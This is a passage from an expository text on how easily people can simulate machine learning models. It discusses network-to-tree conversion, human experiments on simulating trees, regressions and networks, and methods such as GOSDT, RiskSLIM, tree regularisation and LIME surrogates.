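A reader can now see that the network did not learn the symmetry of x², since its pieces on the left don't mirror those on the right. Near x = 0.11 it outputs about −0.23, although no square is negative, and for x = 10 it outputs about 32 instead of 100. The tree also reduced the average number of multiplications and additions per prediction from 16 to two, because it stores already combined weights that the network would have to recompute each time.

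These benefits disappear quickly as networks grow. Aytekin calculates that a first layer of 64 units would give at least 2⁶⁴ branches, which he calls "already intractable", though he hopes that removing unreachable branches will help.

Rewriting a network as an equivalent tree usually doesn't make it easier for a person to simulate. Suppose a clerk calculates by hand the output of a network with a hundred inputs and one layer of thirty hidden units. The network has 3,000 weights between the inputs and the hidden units, and thirty more at the output. A path through the tree has thirty tests, each a weighted sum of all hundred inputs, and the leaf holds a formula with a hundred more weights. The clerk does 3,100 multiplications with the tree instead of 3,030 with the network, which takes almost twelve minutes longer.

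The whole tree has 1,073,741,824 leaves. Removing unreachable branches is unlikely to shrink it. The network has fewer units than inputs, so every pattern of on and off units occurs for some input, unless the units' weight vectors happen to be linearly dependent.

The tree's tests are as hard to interpret as the network's units, and there are vastly more of them, even though the tree looks more transparent because each prediction follows a path of yes-or-no tests. The leaf formula does help with what-if questions, which the clerk can answer with one multiplication as long as the change to the input doesn't switch any unit on or off. But the clerk could get the same formula without building the tree, by noting which of the original network's units are on and combining their weights.

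Computers can at least build such trees in less time and memory than the number of leaves suggests. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a program that creates only the branches that the training data reach, and adds others if new inputs require them. From tests on small networks, they estimate that it could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in about 3 to 30 minutes, while an earlier method would take about 10⁵⁷ seconds. The tree would occupy between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

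Monke and colleagues don't expect anyone to read the trees, which they describe as "possibly too complex to understand" because each test weighs many features. They use the trees to calculate how important each feature is. This is a sensible use of an exact conversion, but people then read a summary of the tree instead of the tree itself.

### How many pieces a network really has

The limit of 2ᵏ can be far too high. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows a network with two inputs, x and y, and six hidden units. Only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur, and they produce three different formulas: 0, −x and −y. Researchers have used six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region, and the network has from three to seven regions depending on the definition.

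A person would find this network much easier to use if someone gave them the three formulas. But finding such a simplification is hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. A network could therefore be equivalent to a single linear formula, and no known efficient method would always detect this.

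Converting a tree to a network lengthens the model much less than converting a network to a tree, which can make it exponentially longer, as it does for parity. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) encodes any decision tree as a three-layer network with one first-layer unit per test. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves if its tests can use a weighted combination of several features, because the branches share the units' weights. So "neural networks are decision trees" is true of what the two classes can express, but it would be badly misleading about length.

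### A compact network against a deep tree

Parity is a clear case of what Lipton had in mind when he ranked some deep trees below compact networks for transparency. The mortgage network extends to twenty features with twenty hidden units, all of which use the same sum:

- s = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀
- hᵢ = ReLU(s − (i − 1)), for i from 1 to 20
- output = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ + … − 2h₂₀

If three features are "yes", the first three units output 3, 2 and 1 and the rest output zero, so the result is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, which is correct because three is odd. Every weight on the inputs is 1, and each unit is easy to interpret because hᵢ is the number of "yes" features beyond the first i − 1. The network fits on a few lines, while the equivalent tree that tests one feature at a time is the full tree of depth 20.

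This network has only 21 patterns of on and off units, because a unit can't be on unless all the units before it are. Rewriting it as a tree gives 20 tests, such as "Are more than three features 'yes'?", and 21 leaves. A tree that can test only one feature at a time needs a million more tests to compute the same function, parity.

*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* introduces "decision complexity" to compare models of different classes, since sparsity is mainly useful within one class. The measure counts nodes in a tree and connections in a neural network. It ranks the parity network and the ordinary parity tree correctly, with scores of 420 and 2,097,151. But a trained network of the same shape, with unrelated weights and units that nobody can name, would also score 420. The parity network is easy to follow because its weights have a pattern, which the count ignores.

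For address lookup, the tree is easier to use. A straightforward network has 1,024 hidden units, one for each pigeonhole. Each unit has eleven input weights, for the ten address bits and the pigeonhole's slip. A person who treated it as an ordinary network would do more than 11,000 multiplications for one prediction, while the tree requires 11 tests.

Lipton's claim therefore holds for some functions but not others, and it is strongest when the task is to understand the whole model. A single prediction takes only twenty tests, even with the parity tree. The examples also depend on somebody having designed the network with a rule in mind. A person reading a compact network whose weights came from training may be in the same position as the clerk.

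## What people can simulate in experiments

People simulating a model can lose their place, miscopy a number or give up, and counts of tests and multiplications don't account for this. To find out how well people do, researchers have given them small models and compared their answers with the models' outputs.

### Running three models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people online to simulate a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort.

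For each model, participants first worked out the yes-or-no output for one input. Then, in a what-if question, the researchers changed one feature value and asked for the new output. The tree came as a diagram. The other two models came as worksheets with a box for every product and sum, so participants needed only arithmetic, and they could type the final sigmoid step into Google. On the what-if question, participants could see their earlier working but had no boxes for redoing it.

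The models had two, three or five features with names like a, b and c, and the researchers created synthetic data for them. They chose the inputs so that either guessing or always answering that the change made no difference would be right half the time.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
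| What-if question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Trees were clearly the easiest. Participants did no better than chance on the what-if question about networks. The gap between logistic regression and networks on the simulation task was small and could also be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar.

The percentages overstate how many participants could simulate each model, because a guess is right half the time. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, only about 54 per cent could simulate the tree, 27 per cent the logistic regression and 20 per cent the network. This correction is rough, because a person can also make an arithmetic mistake and still end up on the right side of the threshold.

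Of the 592 people who simulated the logistic regression model correctly, only 425 (72 per cent) went on to answer the what-if question correctly. This is surprising, because anyone who has the old total and knows the shortcut needs only one multiplication and one addition to update it. For trees the figure was 83 per cent, even though a changed value can send the input down a new path.

Participants spent much less time on the what-if questions than on the simulations. Slack and colleagues think this is because people reasoned from their earlier answers instead of rerunning the model. For neural networks, where the answers were no better than chance, guessing would explain the shorter times just as well.

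Some participants needed more than 30 minutes to simulate a network, and the researchers suspect they kept going because they feared losing their pay. The networks were tiny. The worksheet printed in the paper for a two-feature network has 18 multiplications. (It shows two layers of three hidden units, though the text describes only one.) The researchers had planned to include ten-feature models but dropped them when pilot studies showed how long people were taking.

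Slack and colleagues lost all their data on two of the tree inputs because of a survey error. Participants saw each kind of model only once, and because the features were called a and b, they couldn't notice when an answer was implausible. The researchers describe the tasks as a minimum and say a model shouldn't be called locally interpretable if people can't do them with it.

### Counting operations

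Slack and colleagues compared different kinds of model by counting the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. In their example of a decision tree with two features, the input a = −80 and b = 200 reaches a leaf after five tests and takes 17 operations, while the input a = −64 and b = 115 takes ten tests and 32 operations.

At each test the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. The two totals imply two more operations at the leaf, so a path of d tests takes 3d + 2 operations. A tree's operation count therefore depends only on the path length, not on the size of the model.

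Participants took longer as the number of operations rose with every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only with decision trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, which may have hidden a trend in accuracy. Some participants may also never have understood what the worksheets required.

The ranges for logistic regression and networks also didn't overlap, so it is impossible to tell whether people did worse on networks because networks need more operations or because of something else about them. The researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the largest networks needed that many. No participant had to follow a tree path with 100 operations, which would have about 33 tests.

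A computer's operations also differ from a person's. Counting operations gives the same weight to multiplying 147 by −0.26 as to checking whether a node is a leaf, which a person can see at a glance on a diagram. The count probably works better for comparing two trees than for comparing a tree with a network.

### New concepts slow people most

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes one model harder to use than another of the same kind. They used decision sets, collections of if-then rules that a person scans for the one that applies. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge.

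The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied their length (the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's output), how often the same condition appeared in different lines, and the number of "cognitive chunks", or newly defined concepts. In a lender's rules, for example, a chunk might be "stretched", defined as having a debt ratio above 40 per cent and accounts less than five years old. To apply a rule about stretched applicants, a reader first has to work out whether the applicant meets that definition.

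| Change in the rules | Range tested | Estimated extra time over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| More new concepts | 1 to 5 | about 24 seconds |
| More lines | 2 to 10 | 8 to 9 seconds |
| More terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 5 to 7 seconds |
| More repetition of conditions | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 seconds |

The estimates come from multiplying the effects that Lage and colleagues report by the range they tested. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both meals and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. Length had a significant effect for only one of the two. This was meals according to the paper's text, but its figures suggest it was medicines.

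None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and people apparently dealt with harder rules by taking longer. But participants made more mistakes when judging whether a changed input would alter the outcome than when simulating the rules, and in the experiments on length they also took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

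These results are for people who could already do the task. The researchers recruited 900 participants and analysed 367, excluding most of the others because they had failed the practice questions. If the analysis had included everyone, the harder rules might well have reduced accuracy too.

Giving a concept a name, rather than spelling out its definition each time, slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds. The researchers had expected it to save time. Programmers normally define a repeated condition once and refer to it by name, which shortens the description, but these readers were faster with fewer, longer lines. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Each named concept also appeared only twice in the rules, so readers gained little from learning it.

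Familiar intermediate concepts may make simulation faster. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and co-authors in which they sometimes did. A doctor doesn't have to look up "hypertension", for example, but anyone would have to look up "stretched".

### Tables, trees and rules

A model's layout can matter as well as its content. In a study of credit scoring, Huysmans et al. (2011) compared decision tables with other formats, including trees and rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. According to Lage et al., people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them.

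Other studies cited in the same paper make it hard to rank the formats. Subramanian and co-authors (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables when the subject was games. Lakkaraju and co-authors (2016) asked people to describe where a model's decisions change, and they were faster and more accurate with decision sets than with rule lists. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that people considered trees more understandable than rules.

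Some of these results measure people's preferences and others measure their performance, and the subjects also differ. The advantage of tables can't extend to many conditions, because a full table for ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations.

### Clear models and their mistakes

People might know when to rely on a model if they can simulate it, which is one reason to want such a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood.

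Participants saw a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The model was either "clear", with its weights displayed, or a black box. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same prediction for nearly every apartment after rounding, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. A comparison group had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

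People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those with the clear eight-feature model were the worst, behind even people with a black box, who had only the practice examples to go on. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result. This comparison was unplanned, but finding the same result twice makes a fluke unlikely.

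Participants with a pencil could have calculated the exact answer using eight multiplications. They had only a price scale to mark, without a worksheet like the one in the study by Slack and colleagues, and most of them presumably estimated. Eight visible weights seem to distract someone who is estimating more than they help.

Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the final estimates of people with the clear two-feature model were no closer to its predictions than those of people with the eight-feature black box. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, people with the clear model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to their estimates.

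The experiments also included an apartment that the model was bound to misprice, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. In both experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The weights might have drawn people's attention away from the odd layout. Or, because people who were good at simulating the model had just written down its inflated price, that price might have influenced their own estimates, an effect known as anchoring.

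In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and a clear model no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers left out the simulation question, which removed that source of anchoring. The 800 participants still corrected the model less when they could see its weights. This difference disappeared when the researchers showed them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction therefore looks like the better explanation, though anchoring may have added to the effect in the first two experiments.

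Visible weights can still help some people find a model's mistakes. The researchers designed the strange apartments by reading the weights, noticing how much the model added to the price for each bathroom, and working out where that would cause errors. They were looking for a flaw and had time to find one, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Seeing the weights helped with auditing the model but not with using it. The experiments covered only laypeople and linear models in a single housing market, so they don't show how an experienced valuer would have done.

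### Teachers and a model of their students

A small study, *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025), also found that people liked interpretable models but did not make noticeably better decisions with them. It used three models that predict from a student's past answers whether the student will succeed at the next task. Two also estimated the student's ability in each skill, while the third, a neural network, gave only the probabilities of success.

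When a program chose the tasks, simulated students mastered the material after about six tasks with either interpretable model, but needed a median of 14 with the network. When twelve human teachers chose the tasks instead, they rated the interpretable models as more usable and trustworthy, but their students needed about the same number of tasks with every model. Teachers also stopped too early in 16 per cent of sessions with one interpretable model, compared with 3 per cent with the network.

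The most likely reason is that the teachers didn't depend on the model. They could see each student's past successes and failures and use their own judgement, which would have made up for much of what the network lacked. With only 36 sessions per model, the study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested whether showing teachers an ability estimate helps, not whether they could have calculated one themselves.

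### When a deeper tree seems clearer

The apartment experiments favour small models, but people don't always feel that they understand a smaller model better. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, asked 57 psychology students at Cardiff University to learn how an AI system classified wines by region from seven measurements. Three groups had a decision tree of depth one, two or three as a guide, and a fourth group had no tree. The trees were surrogates for the system, and deeper trees were meant to represent more faithful imitations of it.

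All three groups with a tree were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than the group without one. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long over each decision as those with the shallowest, yet they rated their understanding of the system and their trust in it higher. Students with a tree of depth one or two generally trusted the system less than students who had seen no tree.

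The extra depth made people slower and more confident but didn't measurably change their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think accuracy was already near its ceiling because they had stressed accuracy over speed. A tree with a single test may also look too crude to explain a system that has seven measurements available, and students who thought so would have been right. But feeling that you understand a system is weak evidence that you do, and with about 14 students in each group, the ratings could easily change in a larger study. The researchers doubt that the benefits would continue as trees get deeper.

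*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people predicted the moves of a decision tree playing the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. The tree imitates a neural network that had learned the game. Each participant answered four questions about one tree, then rated their trust in it. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension.

The study provides only weak evidence about what people can simulate. It had no second model for comparison, so a good score would show only that people can follow a diagram. The model is a decision tree whose inputs are 16 numbers that another network extracts from the screen. Nobody knows what these numbers mean, so participants were simulating the tree without understanding it. The tree printed in the paper is also cut down to depth three, while the reported game scores belong to the full tree. A person who follows the printed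 version correctly may still get the full tree's move wrong.

### Predicting a model without seeing inside it

People can sometimes predict a model without following any of its steps. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed each of 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without being told how the algorithm worked, participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

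The researchers had predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions, which they call availability, compactness and alignment. Availability means that the algorithm ranks by a concept people would recognise. Compactness means that this is a single concept rather than several. Alignment means that people apply the concept in much the same way as the algorithm does.

Participants were most accurate when all three conditions held, even when a large language model did the ranking. When one or more failed, their accuracy was close to random guessing, even for an algorithm that did little more than count words. An algorithm simple enough to run by hand could therefore be harder to predict than one with billions of weights. Most of us can guess how a language model will sort posts into political and non-political because we already know what "political" means.

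This kind of prediction is useful, but unlike simulation, it relies on the person's own concept instead of the model, so the person gets no warning when the two differ. In the apartment study, people with a black-box model underestimated its price for the apartment with three bathrooms, apparently because they found the layout strange and assumed the model's price would reflect that. Anyone who did the calculation with the model's weights would have got its actual price. Popowski and colleagues present their conditions as necessary and sufficient, which is a lot to claim from one experiment on one kind of algorithm.

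*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict a model's classifications. Participants saw artificial time series with the part that supposedly decided each classification highlighted, and the researchers controlled how often the highlighting was in the right place. More correct highlighting did not necessarily improve participants' predictions. The paper also notes that a participant could predict well by learning which shape tends to appear under the highlighting, without grasping the rule behind the classifications.

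### Memory, paper and practice

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a group, so the nine letters FBICIANSA count as only three items for someone who recognises the abbreviations FBI, CIA and NSA. Nelson Cowan later put the limit closer to four.

These working-memory limits don't set a maximum size for models, because they apply to what a person holds in mind, and someone with paper needs to hold very little. They can mark their place on a tree diagram, or write each product on a worksheet before adding them up. Working memory matters more for Lipton's stricter sense of simulatability, which requires contemplating the entire model at once, and for people who have to use a model from memory, such as a doctor at a bedside.

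People who work through a model on paper are still limited by time and mistakes. Someone who makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, on average, would complete 20 steps without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. The clerk with three thousand weights was assumed to make no mistakes. With one mistake in every thousand multiplications, the clerk would get through a day without an error only about one day in twenty. Some mistakes wouldn't change a yes-or-no output, but this is still a reason to expect accuracy to fall in long calculations, even if memory plays no part.

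A calculator prevents some of these mistakes, but people can still copy the wrong number or fill in the wrong box. Participants in the study by Slack and colleagues could use a calculator, and 36 per cent still got the logistic regression wrong, so arithmetic can't have been the only obstacle.

Developers who cap the depth of a tree to keep it readable usually choose the number by judgement. The trees discussed earlier had caps of three, four and six. A cap of two would be stricter, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people start to fail beyond it. The Cardiff students were as accurate at depth three as at depth one, and Slack and colleagues did not limit the depth of their trees. A cap of two could still make sense where people need to be fast or have no diagram, because a tree with at most three tests is easy to memorise.

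Practice probably affects performance more than any of these aids does. The Cardiff students classified 60 wines in each phase of the experiment and became much faster, especially between the first phase and the second. When the researchers took the tree away for the last 60, accuracy fell, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the students still benefited from having used it. The comparison with the group that never had a tree isn't quite fair, because that group had classified only 60 wines before its test, while these students had classified 120.

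In a pilot for the apartment study's third experiment, people who had seen the clear two-feature model began to estimate prices close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had absorbed the model's weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and were using them without being asked.

A loan officer who applies a small model every day would probably simulate it far better than the participants in any of these studies. Ana sees the model only once, after a decision about her own loan, so she is closer to the participants who had one attempt at each worksheet, though she has the advantage of knowing what a late payment is.

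## Ways to make a model easier to simulate, and their cost

Ana sees the lender's model only once, so practice won't help her simulate it. The lender could make her task easier by using a small model or by giving her a simpler summary of a large one. A small model may be less accurate, and a summary may be wrong about what the large model does.

### Trees with a penalty on leaves

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present a program called GOSDT that searches for the tree with the lowest value of

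error + λ × number of leaves

The error can be the share of training cases the tree gets wrong, and the developer chooses λ. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and compares the small tree with a larger one.

| | Wrong decisions | Leaves | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 120 | 4 | 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 | 0.12 + 0.004 = 0.124 |
| Larger tree | 100 | 12 | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 | 0.10 + 0.012 = 0.112 |

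The eight extra leaves correct 20 decisions, an average of 2.5 per leaf, so they are worth adding only if λ is below 0.0025, or 2.5 loans in a thousand.

Most tree-growing routines choose one test at a time and prune the tree afterwards, so they can miss a good small tree. In the mortgage check, suppose all four combinations of answers are equally common. Whichever document the routine tests first, half the cases on each side need a flag. Neither test seems to help on its own, although the two together classify every case correctly. Lin and colleagues point out that a developer who uses such a routine also cannot tell how much better the best tree would be.

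Finding the best tree is NP-hard, but GOSDT can rule out large groups of trees without building them. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best total so far is 0.16. If a half-built tree already has seven leaves, and the leaves that the program won't split further account for 100 wrong decisions, every tree grown from it will have a total of at least 0.17, so the program can discard them all. If the search runs to the end, the developer has a proof that no other tree has a lower total on the training data.

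A decision tree from GOSDT can be much smaller than one from the standard routine, CART. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine for Monk 2, a classic test dataset. It estimates that the best programs can handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables within about ten minutes. Numerical features are harder because every possible threshold counts as a separate variable. A popular shortcut skips thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which it lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent.

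A later version of GOSDT uses a set of boosted trees, which people can't simulate, to guide its search for a tree that they can. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) found that this version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than Interpretable AI's commercial program on criminal-justice data and FICO's credit data. Even an optimal tree can have redundant tests on its paths, as the tic-tac-toe tree did.

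### Fewer and rounder weights

For linear models, the best-known way to remove features is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It minimises

squared error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A model with one feature shows why a penalty of λ|w| makes some weights exactly zero. Suppose the error is lowest when the weight w equals a positive number a, and rises as ½(w − a)² away from it. With the penalty added, the slope of the total for positive w is w − a + λ, which is zero at w = a − λ. If a is smaller than λ, the total rises as soon as w is above zero, so the best weight is zero. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes zero. A penalty of ½λw² would only shrink the 0.3 to 0.2, and a person simulating the model would still have to multiply by it.

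A scoring system goes further and allows only small whole numbers as weights, so that people can add up the score in their heads. Developers often make one by rounding the weights of an ordinary model, which can badly distort the scores. In the linear credit model, the weight on the debt ratio is −0.1, which rounds to zero, although the debt ratio took 4.5 points off Ana's score. Multiplying all the weights by ten before rounding would preserve this weight, but each late payment would then subtract 20 points, and Ana would have a longer sum to do.

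Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding by searching only among whole-number weights, such as those from −5 to 5. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

logistic loss + C₀ × number of non-zero weights

The logistic loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. C₀ sets how much of this fit the developer will give up to remove one feature. Unlike the lasso, this penalty doesn't shrink the weights that remain. An earlier version of the method minimises the number of wrong yes-or-no answers instead, so its scores don't translate into probabilities. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) applied that version to screening for sleep apnoea.

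The search is slow in the worst case. On a difficult artificial problem with 20 features and 50,000 cases, a standard algorithm still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's algorithm found a good one in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours. If a developer knows that a disappointing score is the best possible, they also know that the restrictions are too tight and that a longer search won't help.

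CHADS₂, a published score that doctors have used to estimate the yearly risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, shows how little work such a model takes. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Ustun and Rudin reproduce the table that turns points into risk:

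| Points | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which corresponds to a risk of 8.5 per cent. If she also developed diabetes, she would have 5 points and a risk of 12.5 per cent. A doctor can work out both risks without paper.

A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS₂, but a program such as RiskSLIM can learn a score's points from data. Struck and colleagues used RiskSLIM to develop 2HELPS2B, a score from 0 to 7 that predicts seizures in intensive care from a patient's history of seizures and five patterns in a recording of brain activity. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on 670 short recordings from a hospital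 in Taiwan, although its developers had designed it for continuous monitoring. A seizure followed within a day in none of the cases with a score of 0, 12 per cent of those with a score of 1, and all five with a score of 4 or more. The 12 per cent is about what the score's own risk table predicts.

These results are encouraging, although there were only five cases and the data came from one hospital. The arithmetic is easy, but a neurologist has to recognise the patterns in the recording before anyone can add up the points, so most of the difficulty lies in obtaining the inputs.

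### A network that a tree can imitate

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, kept the neural network but trained it to behave more like a small tree. Their method, tree regularisation, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions.
3. Count the tests on each input's path through the tree and take the average.
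4. Add λ times this average to the network's training error.

The penalty measures the work per prediction, not the size of the tree. Wu and colleagues chose it so that a tree with short paths for most patients wouldn't incur a large penalty for long paths in a few unusual cases.

Training a network requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the total, but the fitted tree changes in jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights, and used that estimate when training the first network.

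They tested the method on the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and more than 53,000 people with HIV, and on recordings of American speech. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the sepsis data, when the imitating tree had an average path of two to ten tests, the network's AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with ordinary penalties on the weights. Decision trees trained directly on the data also did worse than the network at short path lengths.

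However, these accuracy figures are for the network. A doctor who follows one of the tree's short paths gets the tree's prediction, which matched the network's in 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the task. One clinician noticed that the tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for some who had it. Wu and colleagues report that this led to useful hypotheses about missing variables. But agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, at 81 per cent, so the strange rule may have come from the tree rather than the network.

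Sometimes no small decision tree fits a good neural network. For such cases, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) proposes a separate tree for each group that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients. A doctor then has to choose the right tree, but knows which patients each tree is for.

### Summaries and the neighbourhood problem

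If the lender already has a large model and doesn't want to retrain it, it can fit a surrogate to the model's predictions. LIME, the method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that came up earlier, fits one near a single input x. It creates variations z of the input, runs the model f on them, and looks for a simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for variations closer to x, so the sum measures how badly g fits the model near x. Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for example by counting its non-zero weights.

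The result depends heavily on what counts as nearby. For example, the mortgage network flags an application with a mortgage on the form but not in the file. There are only four possible inputs, so we can calculate exactly which linear formula has the lowest misfit. In each case below, the application itself has weight 1.

| Weight if one document changes | Weight if both change | Best linear formula |
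|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | x₁ − x₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 + 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last formula implies that neither document affected the flag. The complexity penalty can have the same effect. In the middle row, a penalty above about 0.13 per non-zero weight would remove both weights and leave a constant of 0.52. An applicant who receives one of these formulas can't tell how the lender chose the neighbourhood or the penalty. Wu and colleagues similarly complain that a user may not know which other inputs a local explanation applies to.

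A high rate of agreement between a surrogate and a model can mislead. If a surrogate tree agrees with a model on 90 per cent of 10,000 applicants, the other 1,000 will be given reasons taken from a tree whose output for them is the opposite of the model's decision. The rate also depends on how common each outcome is. If a network predicts death for 7 per cent of patients, a tree that predicts survival for everybody agrees with it 93 per cent of the time.

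A surrogate can also agree with the model on every case and still use different features. In the wage survey, experience was almost exactly age minus years of education minus six, so a surrogate based on age and education could match a model based on experience. Someone who relied on the surrogate to find out whether the model used their age would get the wrong answer. The lender could avoid these problems by making its decisions with the surrogate, but it would have to accept the surrogate's accuracy, even if it was lower.

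### When a shallow tree is enough

Some models have no good shallow surrogate. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies which yes-or-no classifications can be approximated by a shallow tree built from a fixed collection of simple tests. It illustrates the possible outcomes with points on a plane, classified "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside.

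If the tree can only test a point's horizontal position, it can't imitate the circle well for every population of points. When one point is directly above another, both always reach the same leaf, even if one is inside the circle and the other is outside.

If each test in a decision tree can use any straight line, the tree can approximate the circle as closely as anyone wants. But no fixed limit on depth works for every population, because the tree needs more lines when points are concentrated closer to the circle's edge.

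If no points ever fall in a gap around the circle's edge, a polygon that fits in the gap separates the two groups perfectly. When the gap's width is one-tenth of the circle's radius, an octagon fits, so a tree needs at most eight tests. When it is one-hundredth of the radius, the tree needs at most 23.

Bressan and colleagues prove that only three outcomes are possible when the collection of tests is simple, in a technical sense that covers single features and straight lines. Either some level of accuracy is out of reach, or no limit on depth holds in general, or one fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy. There is no intermediate case where the depth has to grow slowly as the accuracy improves.

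The proof assumes that trees of some depth d can do slightly better than guessing on any population. A majority vote among some fixed number r of these trees can then reach any desired accuracy. Putting the trees one below another, so that each input passes through all of them, turns the vote into a single tree of depth r × d.

That tree may be too large to be of use to a person. Ten trees of depth three would combine into one of depth 30, which could have a billion leaves. Parity of twenty features also counts as "interpretable" in this theory because a tree of depth 20 computes it exactly, even though that tree has more than a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues prove that a limit on depth exists, but they don't show that it is low, and they leave open how hard the trees are to find.

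### Whether simple models are less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, who co-authored the work on both GOSDT and RiskSLIM, is the most prominent proponent of the view that models can often be made simpler without losing accuracy. In a 2019 article, she urged developers to use interpretable models when the stakes are high, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterwards. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She also argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong.

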